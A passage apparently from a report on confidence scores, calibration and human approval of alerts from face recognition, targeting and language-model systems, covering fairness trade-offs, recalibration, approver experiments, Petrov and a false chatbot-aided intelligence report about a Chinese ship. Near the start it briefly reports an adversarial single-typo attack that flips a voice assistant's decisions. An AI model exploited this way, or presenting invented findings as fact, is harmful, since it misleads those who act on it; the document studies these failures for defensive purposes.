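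Deliberate changes are worse. A single typo, chosen to do the most damage, changed Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. The decisions that changed in these attacks had a median confidence of 0.9999 beforehand. Requests to a voice assistant are very different from battlefield data, but an enemy has a much stronger motive to find the equivalent of that typo.

### Good averages that hide a bad group

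A score can look accurate overall because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a system gives 1,000 alerts a score of 80%. Of the 900 alerts from open country, 82% are correct, and of the 100 from a town, 62% are correct. Overall, exactly 800 are correct, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But an approver working in the town will find that 38% of her alerts are wrong, almost twice the 20% she expects.

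In Brom's audit, one version of Laya had an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 on Portuguese requests, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Part of the difference is due to small samples. With 50 requests spread evenly over ten score bands, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance. The median category's ECE of 0.142 may therefore be due to chance, but chance is a much weaker explanation for 0.312.

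Auditors can miss such a group if they look only at categories they chose in advance. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a method that searches for where a model is miscalibrated. In synthetic health data, the model had no detectable overall error, but it predicted too little illness in a third of the patient records and too much elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that third. British police face recognition has large measured differences between demographic groups, so a force that turned similarity scores into probabilities would have to test those probabilities separately for each group.

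A stricter pass mark would help. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) proposes counting a category as reliable only if its own error is within a fixed tolerance. In its example, one category fails even though the overall error is 0.07, which many would call excellent. This requires a larger audit, since each category needs enough checked alerts of its own.

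### Equal predictive values, unequal false-positive rates

Even if a police force's alerts pass this stricter test and are equally reliable for every group, innocent people in one group may still be much more likely to be flagged than those in another. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), after a dispute about software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

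Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second are targets. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the targets, and 80% of its alerts are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 300 |
| Hits | 80 | 240 |
| False alarms | 20 | 60 |
| Non-targets | 900 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Group B has more targets, so the system issues more correct alerts about its members. If one alert in five is wrong in both groups, group B must also have more false alarms, and it has fewer innocent people to share them. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *v* for the positive predictive value:

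**False-positive rate = *h* × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*]**

If *h* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the system makes no false alarms or never finds a target.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted scores that were calibrated in each group, with the same average score *x* for targets in both groups and the same average score *y* for non-targets. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *b*, so *b* = *b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y*, which rearranges to *y* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *x*). Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the system never makes a mistake.

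Someone has to choose between equal predictive values and equal false-positive rates. If the force sets a stricter threshold for group B to bring its false-positive rate down to 2.2%, and the hit rate stays at 80%, about 94% of alerts in group B will be correct, against 80% in group A. In practice the hit rate would fall too. An officer acting on an alert has good reason to prefer equal predictive values, because the alert is then equally likely to be correct whoever it concerns. But an innocent member of group B would then be four times as likely to face a stop as an innocent member of group A, and has an equally good reason to object. The mathematics does not settle which of them should prevail, but it does mean that a supplier who advertises one kind of equality should also publish the other figure.

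But police cannot use the theorem to excuse every difference. It applies only when base rates differ, and the recorded base rates may be wrong. If officers have searched group B more often in the past, their records will contain more offenders from group B even where the two groups offend equally. The theorem also doesn't explain the gaps in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the custody-photograph software. At the same assumed base rate, the candidate lists for Black women were less reliable and more likely to contain only innocent people. Better software could have reduced both problems at once.

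### Repairing a score

The most common way to correct miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling. Engineers take the logarithm of the odds implied by each score, divide it by a fixed number called the temperature, and convert the result back into a probability. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 50%, which helps if the system's high scores are too high and its low scores too low. With a temperature of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 90% becomes 75%. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits one set of checked cases and should then test it on another.

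Temperature scaling can work well. In Brom's audit, a single temperature cut the ECE of one version of Laya from 0.232 to 0.022. But it would be wrong for the table of five bands. A temperature of 2 would bring the top band's 90% close to the observed 72%, but would also raise the bottom band's 10% to 25%, when only 8% of those alerts were correct. Replacing each score with the share of correct alerts in its band would fix both. Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a new base rate, because that requires adding the same amount to every log-odds, not dividing it. Nor can it fix scores that a supplier has already rounded to 100%, as Jev does with about three-quarters of its answers.

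An army or police force can instead recalibrate with alerts from the place where it uses the system. This accounts for the base rate, terrain and local behaviour together, but someone has to check whether enough of those alerts were correct. Brom calculates that, for 95% credibility, a claim of 95% accuracy needs 58 checked cases and a claim of 99% needs 298, even if the checkers find no errors. A single error raises the 58 to about 92. The organisation needs this many cases for each group and threshold its claim covers, so a 95% claim for each of five demographic groups would need at least 290 checked alerts, all of them correct.

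If it doesn't have that many, the organisation can withhold the score. For example, it could show a number only where a recent local audit supports it, and otherwise display "not tested here". The rule should use the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the measured accuracy. If someone picks the lowest threshold at which the measured accuracy reaches 95%, the true accuracy will be below 95% about half the time, often because the sample was lucky. In Brom's audit, thresholds chosen this way were unreliable in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test, a method based on a statistical bound, met its standard in all 190.

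With only 250 checked cases and a target of 99%, the stricter method yielded no threshold. It also assumes that future cases resemble the checked ones. On new requests from the same collection of data, it failed in two of six comparisons.

The hardest problem is still uncertain ground truth, especially when the alert says that a man is a fighter. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) offers a partial solution when the checkers' error rates are known. Suppose an analyst recognises every correct alert but also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, and he confirms 68% of the alerts in one score band. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.68 and dividing by 0.80 gives the share of alerts in that band that are actually correct, which is 60%. This works only if he makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the score, which is another reason to hide the scores from him. Measuring his error rates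 also requires knowing the truth about at least some cases.

### Scores with no clear meaning

Testers first need to know what event a score is supposed to predict. A similarity score of 0.90 is especially misleading when a screen shows it as "90%". As the database grows, the chance that the match is correct can fall while the score stays the same. A force could convert similarity into probability by checking past searches, but the conversion would hold only for that software, database and type of photograph.

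The word "confidence" can also refer to several calculations, and Laya and Jev report three between them. If a model gives one of two options a 90% chance of being right, one formula gives a confidence of 90%, another gives 80% and a third gives 53%. Each is correct by its own definition, but only the first is a probability that an auditor can compare directly with the share of correct answers.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) found a similar problem when she used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. Her software extracted a score from the model's word probabilities and marked any answer scoring below 0.99 for human review. Across eight versions of the instructions and settings, accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers marked for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. A manager who saw only the 0.99 threshold could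 not have known that this share varied so much, or that in some versions the software may have read the score before the model had reached its answer.

Running the software again is no substitute for checking its answers, because the topics from all eight versions matched each other on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different topic.

Press reports in 2026 described a US immigration-enforcement tool that gives officers a confidence score for a person's address. Such a score could be the probability that the person lives there now, or a rating of how recent the records are or how many databases agree. If several databases copied the same old address, their agreement adds little evidence. Even a calibrated 90% would apply only to the address, not to whether officers have valid grounds to arrest the person or whether that person is the one who opens the door. If 90% of addresses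 are current, officers have valid grounds to arrest 95% of the people listed, and the two kinds of error are independent, then only about 86% of visits would be to the current home of someone they may arrest.

An address score should be easy to test. When officers visit an address, they often find out whether the person lives there, so the agency could record the answers and compare them with the scores. The agency would also need to include some low-scoring addresses, which it could check against other records without sending anyone.

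### Language models that sound certain

Language models can produce a confidence figure on request, but its meaning varies between models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models that make decisions for AI agents. Google's Gemma had an average confidence of 0.98 and was right 79% of the time. Another model, Vega-27B, had an average confidence of 0.51 and was right 78% of the time. An approver who subtracted 20 points from every score would roughly correct Gemma's average but move Vega-27B's further from its actual accuracy.

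Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, asked five general language models for probabilities in a test of more than 10,000 questions about documents and requests. Each model gave its maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers, and for every model, fewer than 95% of those answers were correct. A user who accepted only the most confident answers therefore could not get 95% accuracy from any of the five. With a target of 90%, two of the models could handle more than 70% of the questions, so their probabilities had some value. Jothi developed a competing model. He also used only one prompt format, and acknowledges that different prompts might change the results.

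Chatbots usually answer without giving a confidence score. The reader has only the prose to judge by, and a false claim can be as clear and well organised as a true one.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September that the report was false and that an analyst had written it with a chatbot's help (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN's account depends on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

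The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

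According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is therefore impossible to say how often that chatbot makes such mistakes. Human analysts also misread manifests, and nothing in the story shows that they do so less often.

But the approvers had no confidence score and, as far as the public accounts show, no error rate for this use of the chatbot. The rarity of nuclear cargo was reason enough to doubt the chatbot's report. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot recognises every such cargo but also wrongly reports one in 1,000 of the other ships. It would make about ten false reports for every correct one, so each report would have only about a 9% chance of being right. Independent intelligence about this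 ship could have raised that figure.

The military could measure the chatbot's error rate by testing it on several hundred manifests for cargoes that inspectors have already identified, including ordinary industrial goods that resemble weapons components. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. The standard format made matters worse, because officials were used to trusting such documents and the layout gave no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A sentence at the top saying so, with the relevant lines of the manifest beneath it, would have given them a reason to check before the aircraft took off.

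## What a score alone does to approval

The officials who read the false report about the Chinese ship had no confidence score. A low score might have made them check the manifest, while a high one might have persuaded them not to. Psychologists have tested how people respond when a machine's suggestion comes with a score or a label, mostly in tasks involving faces and fingerprints. In most of these experiments the participants did not know how often the machine was wrong, and many approvers don't know either.

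### Three faces and three random scores

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, recruited 149 American adults online to play the part of a police facial examiner. Each participant saw a surveillance image of a robber and photographs of three other men, whom a face recognition program had supposedly returned as possible matches with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers had actually found the photographs of these presumably innocent men through an image search, and they assigned the scores to the faces at random.

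Participants rated each man's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7. They then picked the culprit or answered "none of them".

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants gave higher similarity ratings to men with higher scores, but the score had no detectable effect on whom they picked. Of the 149 participants, 110 (73.8%) picked someone, always wrongly, and their choices split almost evenly among the three scores. With only 110 choices, the true share choosing the man scored 98 could be from about 26% to 44%, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

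Even the effect on the ratings is uncertain. The first man on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Only the faces changed order from one participant to the next, so people may simply have favoured whoever came first.

No group saw the same faces without scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed to the 73.8%. In a second task, the same participants saw biographical details instead of scores, and only 56.8% of them picked someone. However, the men in that task had looked less like their robber in a pilot test without scores or details. Both tasks also left out the real culprit, so the study cannot show whether genuine scores would help people find him.

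The biographical details did affect whom people picked. Among those who chose someone in the second task, 51.2% chose a man with convictions for similar crimes, and 22.6% chose one who had served in the US Coast Guard. The other 26.2% chose a man who was already in prison when the robbery happened, which suggests that some participants were not reading closely. On a six-item attention check, 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka kept them in the analysis and argue that inattention usually makes such effects look smaller. A criminal record beside a face may well mislead an officer more than a score does, but one task used white faces and the other Black faces, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

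### Fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in a study

Volunteers in online face-matching experiments know that a wrong choice harms nobody. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) avoided this problem by sending test material to 23 working fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners compared 160 marks of medium or low quality with lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints from a computer search. Most lists did not contain the true match, as in real casework. In the others, the researchers placed it at or near the top or bottom.

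The examiners spent longest on the true match when it came first. They missed 27% of the true matches overall, and position made no significant difference to that average. But when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a true match lower down the list. False matches were rare, with 49 in 55,200 comparisons, or 12 after the researchers removed probable misclicks. They were concentrated among the top candidates, even in some lists where the true match was further down. The computer may also have ranked the most misleading prints highest, so their appearance, as well as their position, may have fooled the examiners.

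In two further experiments, Dror and Wertheim altered the scores, for example by widening the gap between high and low ones. This had little effect on mistakes, although examiners looked for longer at prints with higher scores. Given this and the Towson result, the evidence that a score changes the final choice is rather weak. A police force that hid the scores but still listed the closest match first might therefore leave the stronger influence, the order of the list, in place.

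But the fingerprint scores were typically in the thousands, and nobody would mistake a score of 2,900 for a percentage. The same examiners might have paid more attention to a score of 98, which could be read as one.

### A change in seeing or a change in deciding

A machine's suggestion could affect a person's judgement in two ways. It could make her worse at telling a true match from a false one, perhaps by distracting her from the faces. Signal detection theory calls this ability sensitivity. Or it could change only how much resemblance she requires before she answers "same", which the theory calls the criterion.

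Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured both. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces, six of which showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair had one label in half the surveys and the opposite label in the rest, so a label was equally likely to be right or wrong.

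| Label | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels had no detectable effect on sensitivity, but they shifted the criterion, so volunteers accepted less resemblance as proof of identity when the label was "same person". In the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the labels moved answers by a full step, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. Labels from a computer and from a human had the same influence, although 18% of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and only 8% distrusted a computer's.

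These rates give a rough idea of what approval might achieve. In the invented system, 15 of every 100 alerts are correct. If approvers behaved like the volunteers who saw a "same person" label, they would approve about 11 of the 15 correct alerts and 21 of the 85 wrong ones. Without the label, they would approve about as many correct alerts but only 16 wrong ones. Even with the label, their check would stop three-quarters of the mistakes, but about two-thirds of the alerts they approved would still be wrong. Approvers of real face matches could do worse, because software that searches millions of photographs finds closer lookalikes.

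The labels experiment shows that a machine's verdict changes the answers people give, but it remains unsettled whether a score or label changes what they see. The volunteers would have given the same answers whether the label made every pair look slightly more alike or led them to lower their standard. The higher ratings at Towson fit a change in perception, but participants might have reported a stronger resemblance because they deferred to the program.

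Dror and Wertheim offer a possible reason why ratings changed but choices did not. A bias changes a decision only if it pushes someone past the point where she would decide differently. If two faces look nothing alike, a score of 98 may raise her rating from 1 to 2, but her answer will still be "no". On this account, the danger is greatest with blurred or partly hidden faces, where her own judgement is already close to that point.

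### What a bare "match" hides

A system that displays only "match" removes one influence on the approver, but it also hides whether an alert was just above the threshold or far above it. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested how this affects people's judgement in a task like a passport check. Only 16 of the 160 pairs of faces showed two different people.

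Participants in London judged each pair of faces without help and then again with the output of a real face recognition program. One group of 54 saw the program's similarity score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Unlike the volunteers in the other experiments, both groups knew that the program had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests and that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the format rather than of ignorance about errors.

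The program's help improved both groups' ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. But the people who saw only its decisions were more inclined to answer "match", even when judging a pair before seeing the program's answer. This tendency was already strong in the first 40 pairs. The rarity of mismatches may explain part of it. An earlier study that Mueller and colleagues cite found that people missed nearly half of the mismatches when these made up 10% of pairs, compared with a quarter when they made up 50%. Seeing similarity scores seems to have weakened the tendency by reminding people that some matches were doubtful.

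The scores also affected confidence. People who saw them changed their answers much more when the score was far from 0.5 than when it was close. People who saw only the decision changed their answers by about the same amount in both cases, so they became too confident about borderline pairs.

This is the best-tested of the proposed explanations for how a machine's output affects approval, but the researchers ran the two groups as consecutive experiments instead of assigning people to them at random. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be due to who took part in each.

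The habit of agreeing could be much more harmful outside passport checks. In the experiment, nine in ten pairs were matches, so it was reasonable to expect the next pair to match. An approver sees only alerts, so the system has labelled every case she sees a match, whether 90% of its alerts are correct or 15%. She could learn to agree with a poor system just as quickly, unless someone regularly told her which of her approvals had been wrong. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

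Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the similarity score, while Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the most cautious course is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. These recommendations are easier to reconcile than they look, because the first compares showing a score with showing the system's decision alone, and the second compares it with showing no machine verdict at all. Stewart and Kukucka also propose a compromise in which the user records a judgement before seeing the score and the system logs any change. For faces, this seems better than either extreme. It would do little for an officer reviewing a name on a list of suspected militants, because without further intelligence he would have nothing to judge before seeing the score.

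### Reading 98 as a 98% chance

People probably read a score of 98 as a 98% chance that the alert is correct, but none of the four studies tested this. At Towson, the instructions explained that a higher score meant greater similarity, and nobody asked participants how likely they thought each match was to be right. The London participants sensibly treated scores far from the threshold as more certain, but the researchers had explained the scale to them beforehand.

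Researchers could easily test this by showing trained officers the same alert with "98", "similarity 98" or no score, and asking how many of 100 such alerts they would expect to be correct. If the answers for "98" clustered near 98, the label on the screen would need to change. If officers gave similar answers in every condition, the main problem would be their expectations about the system as a whole.

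### People who overrule a machine that is right

The London experiment is also evidence that people do not accept every answer a machine gives them. The program was right about all 160 pairs, so anyone who copied its answers would have got a perfect score, but nobody got one. Participants often overruled the program even though they knew how accurate it had been. Mueller and colleagues report a similar result from five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, whose participants also knew the program's accuracy. Most did better with the program than alone, but they overturned many of its correct answers and failed to catch its mistakes.

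People may overrule a program because they judge similarity differently than it does. In the London study, human and computer similarity ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5 for matching pairs. Someone who can see two different hairlines may trust what she sees over a score. Participants who trusted artificial intelligence more in general were not clearly more willing to follow the program, so making officers more sceptical of AI might not change how they handle a particular alert.

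Overruling alerts protects people only if the overruled alerts are the incorrect ones. An approver who refused 30 of every 100 alerts at random would look independent, but if 15% of the alerts were correct before her review, 15% of those she approved would be correct too. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the checking works. An organisation would have to check whether the refused alerts were wrong more often than the approved ones.

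### How far volunteers resemble approvers

Three of the four studies used members of the public, who faced few consequences for a mistake. Stewart and Kukucka paid their participants $2.65 each. An officer who may have to defend an arrest in court has more reason to look carefully, and professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match.

But many of the people who use these systems are less expert than that comparison suggests. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Experience alone is not enough, because officers who never find out whether a match was correct cannot learn from their mistakes. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which passport officers were no better than untrained people at matching faces. In another study, which Stewart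 and Kukucka describe as the only direct comparison, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students.

None of the experiments involved a commander approving a strike. A commander might check more carefully than a volunteer because he fears killing civilians, or approve sooner because he fears for his own troops. Military approvers also judge intercepted calls, movements and video, and people may not respond to a score beside such evidence as they do to a score beside a face. The laboratory results are good reason to test trained approvers on their own systems, but they can't show how many wrong strikes a score would cause.

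### Clicking "accept"

There is little public evidence of how military users respond to recommendations at work. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of a US Army artillery targeter who used the Maven Smart System. He was sceptical at first but came round to it, and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little insight into why the software had flagged them.

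His experience resembles the habit of agreement in the London experiment, and the pace of work may have encouraged it. Manson reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. That is one target every 17 seconds, day and night. Many people share the work, but if their number stayed the same and the system ran at full capacity, each target would get a fifth as much attention as before.

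The account is second-hand and concerns one unnamed man. It leaves out what share of the targets were correct and whether he saw confidence scores. If nearly all the targets were genuine, he was right to accept nearly all of them. His click may also have passed a target to someone else for approval instead of authorising a strike. Worryingly, he could apparently see so little of the software's reasons that he might have clicked the same way if half the targets had been wrong.

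### Petrov and the highest reliability

The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's warning is from 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a secret Soviet command centre. Early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov correctly reported a malfunction. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a launch.

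Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. In a 1999 Washington Post report that the National Security Archive cites, he explained that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He told the BBC that the alert's clarity also made him suspicious, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. Those checks may all have relied on the same satellite data, in which case one misleading reflection could have passed them all.

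Petrov also knew that ground radar had not confirmed a launch. He considered the radar more reliable than the satellites, according to an Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). But the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of radar confirmation in the first minutes was weak evidence against an attack.

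Petrov's argument about the five missiles relied on the base rate. Suppose the chance of a five-missile American attack on any given night was one in a million, and the chance that the satellites would falsely report one was one in 10,000. Even if the satellites were certain to detect a real attack, a false alarm would be 100 times as likely as a true one, so a warning would have only about a 1% chance of being right. A reliability rating of "highest" would not change this unless the rating was much rarer among false alarms than among real attacks. Petrov had no such figures, and he put the odds at 50-50.

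At those odds, refusal was still the better choice. If the missiles were real, neither choice would have stopped them, although dismissing the warning could have delayed or prevented a Soviet response. If they were not, confirming the warning could have started a nuclear war. When a mistaken approval would be much worse than a mistaken refusal, an approver can reasonably refuse an alert without thinking it is probably wrong.

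Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's strongest assurance, but it is weak evidence of how often people do. He is famous because he was right, and he told his story decades later. He was also unusual. He believed his colleagues, whom he described as professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. He faced one extraordinary warning, whereas Manson's targeter faced a steady stream of routine ones. He also had some independent evidence, which the targeter may not have had.

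The refusal may also have mattered less than people commonly believe. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would in any case have waited for radar to confirm an attack before retaliating. If he is right, the Soviet Union did not depend on one officer's reading of one system's reliability rating, because the decision to retaliate required evidence from different equipment.

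## Presenting error rates so that approvers can use them

Petrov had to guess how far he could trust the satellites. An organisation that has audited its system can instead tell approvers how often its alerts are wrong. Whether this changes their decisions depends partly on which figure they get, and experiments suggest that even the best figure has limited effects.

### Friend or unknown

Soldiers deciding whether to fire face a simple form of the problem. In a study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), which Du and colleagues summarise, participants tried to tell friends from enemies using an imperfect identification aid. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but its only other answer, "unknown", could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral. The researchers told half the participants the aid's positive predictive value, which improved their trust in the aid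 and their reliance on it.

The figure probably helped because "unknown" is easy to read as "enemy". If only 60 of every 100 "unknown" soldiers were hostile, someone who fired at all of them would fire at 40 people who were not hostile.

In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed predictive values as either a pie chart or a random mesh, each in an integrated and a separated layout. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the mesh and with the integrated layout. This is modest evidence for putting an error rate next to the alert instead of elsewhere on the screen.

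Other experiments were less encouraging. In a sonar task, rings that showed how likely a target was did not help people distinguish targets from noise. In another task, people who knew an automated monitor's hit rate seemed to do no better than people in an earlier study who didn't know it. Because these studies had disclosed different kinds of figures, Du and colleagues compared the kinds directly.

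### One detector described in three ways

Du and colleagues had 60 university students monitor simulated drones. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which represented keeping a swarm of drones level. At the same time, they had to report whether a person appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. They could see either the circle or the photographs, but not both at once, and switching took half a second. An automated detector gave a "Danger" alert when it recognised a person and otherwise stayed silent. A student who received an alert could report a threat immediately or look at the photographs first.

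Each student did 50 ten-second trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. A person appeared in 15 of each 50 trials. The weaker detector found 13 of these people and gave 11 false alarms, while the stronger one found 14 and gave four false alarms. The researchers described these results differently to three groups.

| Group | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | Right in 74% of trials | Right in 90% of trials |
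| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 78% of alerts and 97% of silences are right |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | Finds 87% of threats and stays silent in 69% of trials without one | Finds 93% of threats and stays silent in 89% of trials without one |

Before starting, every student had to calculate the relevant kind of figure correctly from an example, and the figure stayed on the screen throughout. These students probably understood their figures better than most approvers would after a short briefing.

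| | Overall success | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted a silence without checking, weaker detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Trusted a silence without checking, stronger detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Accepted an alert without checking, weaker detector | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Accepted an alert without checking, stronger detector | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Average score out of 15, weaker detector | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
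| Average score out of 15, stronger detector | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

Predictive values helped most when the detector was silent. Students who knew that 92% of silences were right usually concentrated on the crosshair instead of checking the photographs. Those who were given the hit and correct-rejection rates kept checking, and had the lowest total scores. The researchers had not told them how common threats were, so they could not work out how likely a silence was to be right.

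Someone who approves force acts on alerts, though, and no format significantly changed how often students accepted an alert without checking it. This result matters most for approvers, because disclosing error rates is supposed to prevent blind acceptance.

The format may still make a difference. With the weaker detector, students who had predictive values accepted 18% of alerts unchecked, compared with 33% for those who had hit rates. A lower rate is better here because nearly half the alerts are false. But with about 20 students in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 35 percentage points to an increase of about four. Given how much the students varied, researchers would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

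The task was also much easier than approving a strike. Checking took seconds, and a student lost at most five points for a wrong report. Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of blind acceptance. By that standard, students should have accepted 54% of the weaker detector's alerts unchecked, so Du and colleagues conclude that they checked too often. This standard would be indefensible for strikes, since 54 alerts picked at random from 100 would include about 25 wrong ones. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and for lethal force the rate of blind acceptance should be close to zero.

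Students who knew only the overall success rate scored almost as well as those with predictive values. This is weak support for giving approvers an overall accuracy figure, because that figure can overstate how often alerts are right by much more when targets are rarer. Threats appeared in 30% of the trials, and for the weaker detector the overall figure of 74% was 20 percentage points higher than the share of alerts that were right. In the invented system, where only 1% of people are targets, the gap is about 80 points.

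### Base rates in words and in counts

An organisation could instead give approvers the error rates and the base rate, and leave them to do the calculation themselves. One obstacle is base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how rare something is.

Natural frequencies make the calculation easier by replacing percentages with counts of people. For the invented system, a briefing officer could say that 10 of every 1,000 people are targets, and that the system flags nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the other 990, so only nine of the 59 or so people flagged are targets. Du and colleagues cite several studies in which people reasoned more accurately with natural frequencies, although they used percentages in their own experiment. Von Felten and colleagues point out that natural frequencies still require some mental arithmetic. They also cite evidence that icon arrays,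 grids of small symbols with some highlighted in colour, reduce base-rate neglect.

An approver who reads "15 of 100 such alerts are right" does not need to do any arithmetic. The research on natural frequencies is about people who must work out an answer, so it is not direct evidence that "15 of 100" is better than "15%". The count does have a practical advantage beside a photograph, where "15%" could look like a score for that person, whereas "15 of 100 such alerts" clearly describes a group.

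Telling people that something is rare may not be enough if a machine keeps reporting it. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Participants used each of two AI tools to diagnose 60 patients. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, a fault known as class imbalance. Each tool was right in half of the cases the researchers selected.

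Before receiving advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they took some account of its rarity. But the results imply that they still chose it in about a quarter of cases, far too often for a disease with six local infections. The unbalanced tool's advice doubled the odds of a dengue diagnosis. Over the trials, participants using this tool also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. With the balanced tool, they chose dengue less often over time.

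They were also less willing to accept the unbalanced tool's help. When their first answer was wrong and the tool's was right, they switched to the tool's answer in 12% of cases, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. People can therefore adopt a system's bias even when they distrust it.

A force-recommending system that issues many false alerts resembles the unbalanced tool in that it repeatedly reports something rare. An officer who learns at a morning briefing how few people in the district are targets may no longer give that figure much weight after 60 alerts. Repeating it beside every alert might help, but the experiment did not test this, since participants received the information about rarity only at the start.

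### Hearing a rate and experiencing it

Approvers might not need a stated error rate if they could learn it from experience. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested this by having volunteers in the UK judge 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 with answers from a simulated face recognition system. In one experiment, they told the volunteers the system's exact accuracy, which was 92.9% for some groups and 54.8% for others. In the next, they told new volunteers only that the system would be right on "most" trials.

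| Accuracy of the system | Volunteers who knew the rate, alone and then aided | Volunteers who did not, alone and then aided |
|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | 76.6%, then 84.0% | 74.3%, then 81.2% |
| 54.8% | 73.9%, then 73.6% | 76.0%, then 75.0% |

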